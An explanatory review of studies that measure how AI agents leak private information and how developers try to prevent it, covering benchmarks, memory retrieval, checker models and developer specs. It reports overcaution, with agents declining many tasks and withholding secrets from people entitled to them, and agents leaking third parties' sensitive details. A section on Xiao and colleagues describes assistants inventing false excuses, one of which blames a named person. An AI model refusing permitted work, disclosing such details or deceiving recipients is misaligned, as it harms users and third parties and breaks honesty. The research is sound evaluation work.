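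Researchers need both scores, because an agent could avoid leaks by never writing anything. If *L* is the share of scenarios with a leak and *R* is the share in which the agent declined to act, the leak rate among the tasks it attempted is

*L* / (1 − *R*).

In one test from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked information in 18.8% of scenarios, but it declined 41.9% of them. Among the 58.1% it attempted, the leak rate was 32.4%.

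Most of these tests rely on contextual integrity, so a test may require a model to share a fact with one recipient and withhold it from another. In an early test, ConfAIde (2023), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues described short situations in a prompt and found that models often revealed information they should have withheld. For PrivacyLens (2024), Yijia Shao and colleagues collected 493 sensitive situations from American regulations, research and crowdsourcing. They expanded each into a story and a record of an agent's steps, then asked a model to take the last step. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) note in *PrivacyFlow* that this design gave the model all the material in advance and judged a single action. Agents now search for the material themselves, but researchers still build new tests from the PrivacyLens situations.

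### Agents with several applications

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, which tests AI agents on everyday requests in a workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Nobody tries to trick the agent, but information it should not share may be next to information it needs, the request may be vague, or the content may be appropriate for one recipient but not another. Across 117 scenarios, 15 models on average completed the task 68.8% of the time and leaked information 67.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2% of the tasks and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%, so a model's success at the tasks was a poor guide to its discretion.

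In that experiment, the models read the apps' contents as text and wrote one message. Goel and Gurevych then had Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 operate the apps step by step. Both had been among the three models that leaked least on the tasks they attempted. Opus leaked in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message, and Sonnet in 8 of 10. The samples are small because many runs reached the 20-step limit before producing a message.

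In one run, the user said that Nora had asked for a status update and told the agent to check the to-do list and send her "the remaining". Opus sent all twelve items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. The scoring counted four as leaks. A sensible human assistant would have left out the vet, but the agent arguably sent what the user asked for. The leak rate therefore depends partly on who wrote the lists.

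Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on AgentCIScope, which has 936 tasks across 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. They ran eight models in four frameworks (the software that turns a model into an agent), in 12 combinations. Every combination completed at least 93.8% of the tasks. Leak rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate also depended on the framework, with GPT-6 Astra leaking in 36.9% of tasks in one and 45.0% in another. When the researchers ran each task five times, even the combination that leaked least did so at least once in 46.0% of tasks.

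The agents were much better at protecting facts that look sensitive in any context. On average they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the US Social Security numbers they were meant to protect, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A hotel booking that is harmless to share with a travel companion may be damaging to share with an employer, so an agent can only protect it by considering the recipient.

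In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) turned 389 of the PrivacyLens situations into tasks on working email, chat, calendar and document servers. Five models leaked protected facts in 46.8% of tasks on average, while other models rated their helpfulness at 2.60 out of 3. Wang and Zhang also recorded what the agents read, and 79.2% of the protected facts appeared in something an agent opened. Some of this exposure is unavoidable, because one email often contains both a fact the agent needs and one it should not share.

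### Memory between conversations

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has more facts it could share inappropriately. In *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) simulated 48 people with almost 32,000 documents, including chats, purchases and past conversations with an AI assistant. Five models answered messages on these people's behalf, using software that retrieved related passages from the documents. Another model played an acquaintance who tried, for up to ten rounds, to learn a secret.

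The assistants gave the secret away completely in 15.8% of conversations. The leak rate was 16.3% when the other person asked directly and 15.3% when they steered the talk towards a related subject. The assistants also withheld secrets from people entitled to know them about 36% of the time. The main weakness was the step that fetched documents, which brought up one containing a secret in 62.8% of the turns with someone who should not have learned it. The software matched passages by topic and ignored whom the user had told. For example, if a user discusses resigning with a colleague and later asks for an email to her manager about "future goals", the resignation chat is the closest match, and the assistant mentions her new job.

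Jenkins and colleagues add that when an agent has memory, the facts it collects are less tied to the purpose they were collected for, and that it can store facts nobody stated. For example, if an agent suggests a run and the user declines, the agent may have learned something about her health.

Staab and colleagues at Google made another benchmark, also called PrivacyBench, to test how leaks accumulate. It has 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails and appointments arriving between tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 89.5% of single tasks without a leak, but only 52.9% of whole sequences. That is close to what independent errors would produce, since 0.895⁶ is about 0.51. At the same rate, about 4% of users would get through thirty such tasks without a leak.

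### Why the results differ

| Test | What researchers tested | Leaks without safeguards | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCIBench | 15 models, 117 scenarios | 67.9% of scenarios on average | 68.8% on average |
| AgentCIScope | 12 combinations of model and framework, 936 tasks | 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks | 93.8% to 99.3% |
| AgentPrivArena | 5 models, 389 tasks | 46.8% of tasks on average | 2.60 out of 3 for helpfulness |
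| PrivacyBench (Mukhopadhyay and colleagues) | 5 models, 48 simulated people | 15.8% of conversations on average | Secrets wrongly withheld about 36% of the time |
| PrivacyBench (Staab and colleagues) | 6 models, 5,873 tasks | 10.5% to 31.9% of tasks | 0.85 to 0.97 out of 1 |

Results for the same model sometimes differ between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% of AgentCIBench scenarios, 79.3% of AgentCIScope tasks and 16.6% of the tasks set by Staab and colleagues. GPT-5.4 leaked far less than Gemini on AgentCIBench, but the two models tied on Staab and colleagues' tasks.

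Much of the gap comes from how researchers chose the tasks. Goel and Gurevych used a search program that favoured scenarios in which trial models leaked. Guo and colleagues rewrote their instructions to encourage extra detail, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which a trial agent leaked. Staab and colleagues also planted traps, but kept the tasks that agents handled well. Their results may overstate Gemini's performance, because Gemini models wrote the scenarios and judged the answers. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted only complete disclosure of a secret as a leak, while the others counted disclosure of any forbidden fact.

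None of these rates estimates how often an assistant leaks in ordinary use, and Goel and Gurevych warn against reading theirs that way. Despite their differences, the studies found that agents often leak private information while doing the task well. When Staab and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, 67 of the 87 privacy failures came in steps that completed the user's request. In one scenario, the agent included someone's history of addiction recovery when sharing volunteers' details with a food bank coordinator.

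### Instructions and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful, but researchers disagree about how well this works. When Goel and Gurevych had three models state who the recipient was and what was appropriate for that person before writing, leaks among attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and task completion rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cut leaks from 15.8% to 5.1% with a privacy instruction, though one model, Kimi-K2, leaked more with it when an acquaintance asked directly. Wang and Zhang saw leaks fall only from 46.8% to 43.0%. Staab and colleagues found that an instruction changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse with it.

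A vague instruction to protect privacy doesn't help much if the model fails to recognize that a fact is private. But vagueness is only part of the explanation, because Wang and Zhang also gave models an exact rule, and the models still leaked private information in about 41% of tasks. Timing may matter more. Goel and Gurevych's models started with all the material and wrote one message, so they applied the rule as they wrote. The agents in the two less successful experiments searched, read and acted over many steps, and an instruction given at the start probably had less influence by the end.

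Developers can also train models to make this judgement. In 2025 Guangchen Lan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards the answers that score best, to teach models to reason about who should know what. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, accept that this reduces inappropriate disclosure, but object that the model still makes the decision and may decide differently next time. Goel and other colleagues reported in 2026 that harmless further training can break a model's ability to judge what is appropriate in a given setting, so a company that adapts a model for its own customers would need to test it again.

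### Checking before anything leaves

Wang and Zhang got much better results from a second model that checks the agent's work. Each time the agent reads something, the checker lists the facts in it by the five parameters of contextual integrity. Before the agent sends a message, the checker compares the draft with its list and lets each fact through, makes it vaguer or blocks it. This cut the average leak rate from 46.8% to 17.8%, while helpfulness fell only from 2.60 to 2.59.

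They also changed what the checker looked for. The leak rate was 26.5% when it checked only whether a fact identified someone other than the user, and 19.7% when it checked whether the task required the fact, which is data minimisation. The full test of contextual integrity did clearly better than the first check, but only slightly better than the second.

The checker's list missed 29.5% of the protected facts the agent had read, and the checker can't stop a leak of something it never listed. It also made some messages too vague to answer anything. Goel and Gurevych got worse results with a filter that saw the draft but did not know the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but completed tasks fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter also removed facts that the recipient needed.

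PrivacyFlow, the method Staab and colleagues propose, checks an agent's whole plan before the agent acts. One part of the system notes where each fact came from and why the user has it. Another works out what each recipient could deduce by combining the new facts with what they already know. This catches leaks that a list of forbidden words would miss. In one scenario, an agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under investigation. After these checks, the system carries out the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user.

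Across six models, this reduced the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's usefulness score fell only from 0.970 to 0.942, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.902 to 0.716. Gemini also took about four times as long. Asking the user for approval improves the scores further, but sometimes the requests are so frequent that they defeat the purpose. GPT-5.4 did at least half the work with no unapproved leak in 98.2% of sequences, but it asked for approval in 89.4% of tasks. The "user" was another model that approved most requests, and a real user might soon do the same out of habit.

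### Limits the model can't change

Thornton and colleagues think no model should decide who may see a record. In their design, an ordinary program stands between the assistant and an organisation's files. It looks up the requester's role and the document's label, and hands over the document only if the rules allow it. It doesn't use the wording of the request, so rephrasing a request can't widen access. They tested the program on all 2,520 pairings of 105 invented documents, mostly a clinic's, with 24 invented people, and it applied the written rules correctly every time.

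Deciding who should write the access rules is harder. When models labelled the same documents, they usually recognised what kind of record each one was, matching the human label on 78% to 86% of documents. But they matched the human list of who could open each document on only 23% to 80%. When a model labelled the documents five times from identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. One person wrote the human lists, so some mismatches may be reasonable disagreement, but that does not excuse a model's inconsistency between runs.

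Their explanation is that the document doesn't contain the answer. The text of a psychiatric note shows that it is sensitive, but not which nurses the clinic allows to read it. Someone accountable has to make that decision and write it down.

This check suits an organisation where many people share one set of files. It is less useful to a person with her own assistant, because she is entitled to everything in her accounts and the program would hand it all over. The agent that sent Nora the to-do list would have passed the check. In that case, an outside limit could help only by controlling what the agent sends.

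### Leaving out, blurring or replacing

Once an assistant has decided that the supervisor shouldn't hear about the interview, it can leave the reason out, make it vaguer ("a professional matter"), or replace it with a false one ("a training session"). Xiao and colleagues compared these three options across seven models and 792 scenarios. A simulated recipient asked two natural follow-up questions, and then another model tried to guess the private facts from the conversation.

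They scored each conversation as (1 − *H*) × *U*. *H* is the average score of the guesses, where an exact guess gets 1, the right general category gets 0.5 and a miss gets 0. *U* measures, from 0 to 1, how well the reply met the user's goal and satisfied the recipient.

| What the assistant does with the detail | Combined score | Rise in exact guesses after the follow-up questions | How natural the reply seemed, out of 5 |
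|---|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 0.694 | 6.2 points | 4.40 |
| Leaves it out | 0.730 | 8.3 points | 3.64 |
| Makes it vaguer | 0.664 | 11.8 points | 3.41 |
| Replaces it with a false one | 0.764 | 3.9 points | 4.35 |

Giving vague answers worked less well than hiding nothing. The answers sounded evasive, so the recipient asked more questions, and the assistant's replies gradually moved closer to the truth. The false detail worked best because the recipient had no reason to ask about it.

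Xiao and colleagues deny that this is deception in any troubling sense. They say that people may manage what others learn about them, and that the supervisor needs only enough to approve the leave and arrange cover. They exclude medical, legal and safety matters, where the recipient needs the truth. One of their comparisons is to an employee who mentions "a personal appointment" when she is going to therapy. But her statement is true, unlike "a training session", which would give the supervisor a reason to complain if he later found out.

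They also say that an assistant should invent things only about its own user, but one of their examples breaks that rule. When a partner asks about a colleague who is in trouble at work, the assistant says the partner has mixed up the names, and it blames somebody called Michael Torres. The comparison also leaves out the honest option of saying that one would rather keep something private, which is how many people would answer a nosy question. The instructions for omitting a detail forbade the assistant to say this.

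### What developers tell their models

Companies also write general rules for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version of the spec, OpenAI committed to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". It has also said that a model should never give detailed instructions for violating someone's privacy.

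The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* outlines an earlier version of the spec, in which "Protect people's privacy" was one of the platform rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override. That version restricted sensitive personal data but let the model transform what a user supplied, for example by translating a medical letter. Context also mattered in an example from the first version, in 2024, where the model could give out a public official's office telephone number but not the official's personal one.

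Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance against many other values, such as access to information and people's autonomy. Businesses that build products on Claude face a firmer limit, since they can't direct it to collect users' data illegally.

OpenAI's approach therefore relies more on rules and Anthropic's more on the model's own judgment. Rules are easier to check, and their effects are easier for users to predict. But a rule against revealing private information does not settle what to tell the supervisor, because the interview is private from her and perhaps not from the user's partner. A model with good judgment can take that difference into account. Claude and GPT-6 models leaked the least in Guo and colleagues' test, but the test can't show how much the written rules contributed.

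### Whose norms?

Each of these remedies needs a standard of what is appropriate, and people disagree about it. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which people judged the same disclosure differently according to their experiences and preferences. To handle this, Guo and colleagues had a model judge each fact as three imaginary people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, and protected a fact only if all three objected to sharing it. That makes the remaining cases fairly safe, but it removes the disputed ones, and a single model played all three people. Goel and Gurevych accept that norms vary between cultures, organisations and users, and advise anyone using their scenarios to adapt them.

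A deeper objection is that contextual integrity itself no longer fits agents, which may work in several settings at once. Jenkins and colleagues report that their workshop could not agree on how to respond. Some participants wanted to discard the theory, because no space yet has well-defined norms for agents and because agents help to shape the settings they work in. In one of the workshop's examples, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another. The first restaurant still has the address, and the user might have preferred the second from the start.

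Others at the workshop thought the theory's basic idea was sound and only its application had to change. Nissenbaum seems to agree, since she co-wrote a 2026 Google Research paper which argues that agents should uphold the norms of each setting by design. Thornton and colleagues also lend the theory support by noting that contextual integrity tests a flow of information against a norm but does not supply the norm. Any theory that replaced it would therefore also need somebody to decide what information restaurants may keep.

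The defence works well in the restaurant case. A restaurant that turned someone away by telephone would have no reason to keep her address. If we take Nissenbaum's advice and start from the older activity, a booking made by an agent can follow the same norm.

Memory is harder because a single store holds facts from every setting. KC and colleagues argue that this is where the theory is most useful. If someone tells a chatbot about an illness to get health advice and has agreed to its memory feature, collecting and storing that fact is not wrong. Under the theory, the wrong occurs when the illness turns up in an email to a colleague, because the information has moved from one setting to another. The researchers propose that a system should store each fact with the limits of its original setting and enforce those limits when it retrieves the fact. An assistant built that way would have a basis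 for leaving the illness out of the email, unlike one that chooses memories only by topic.
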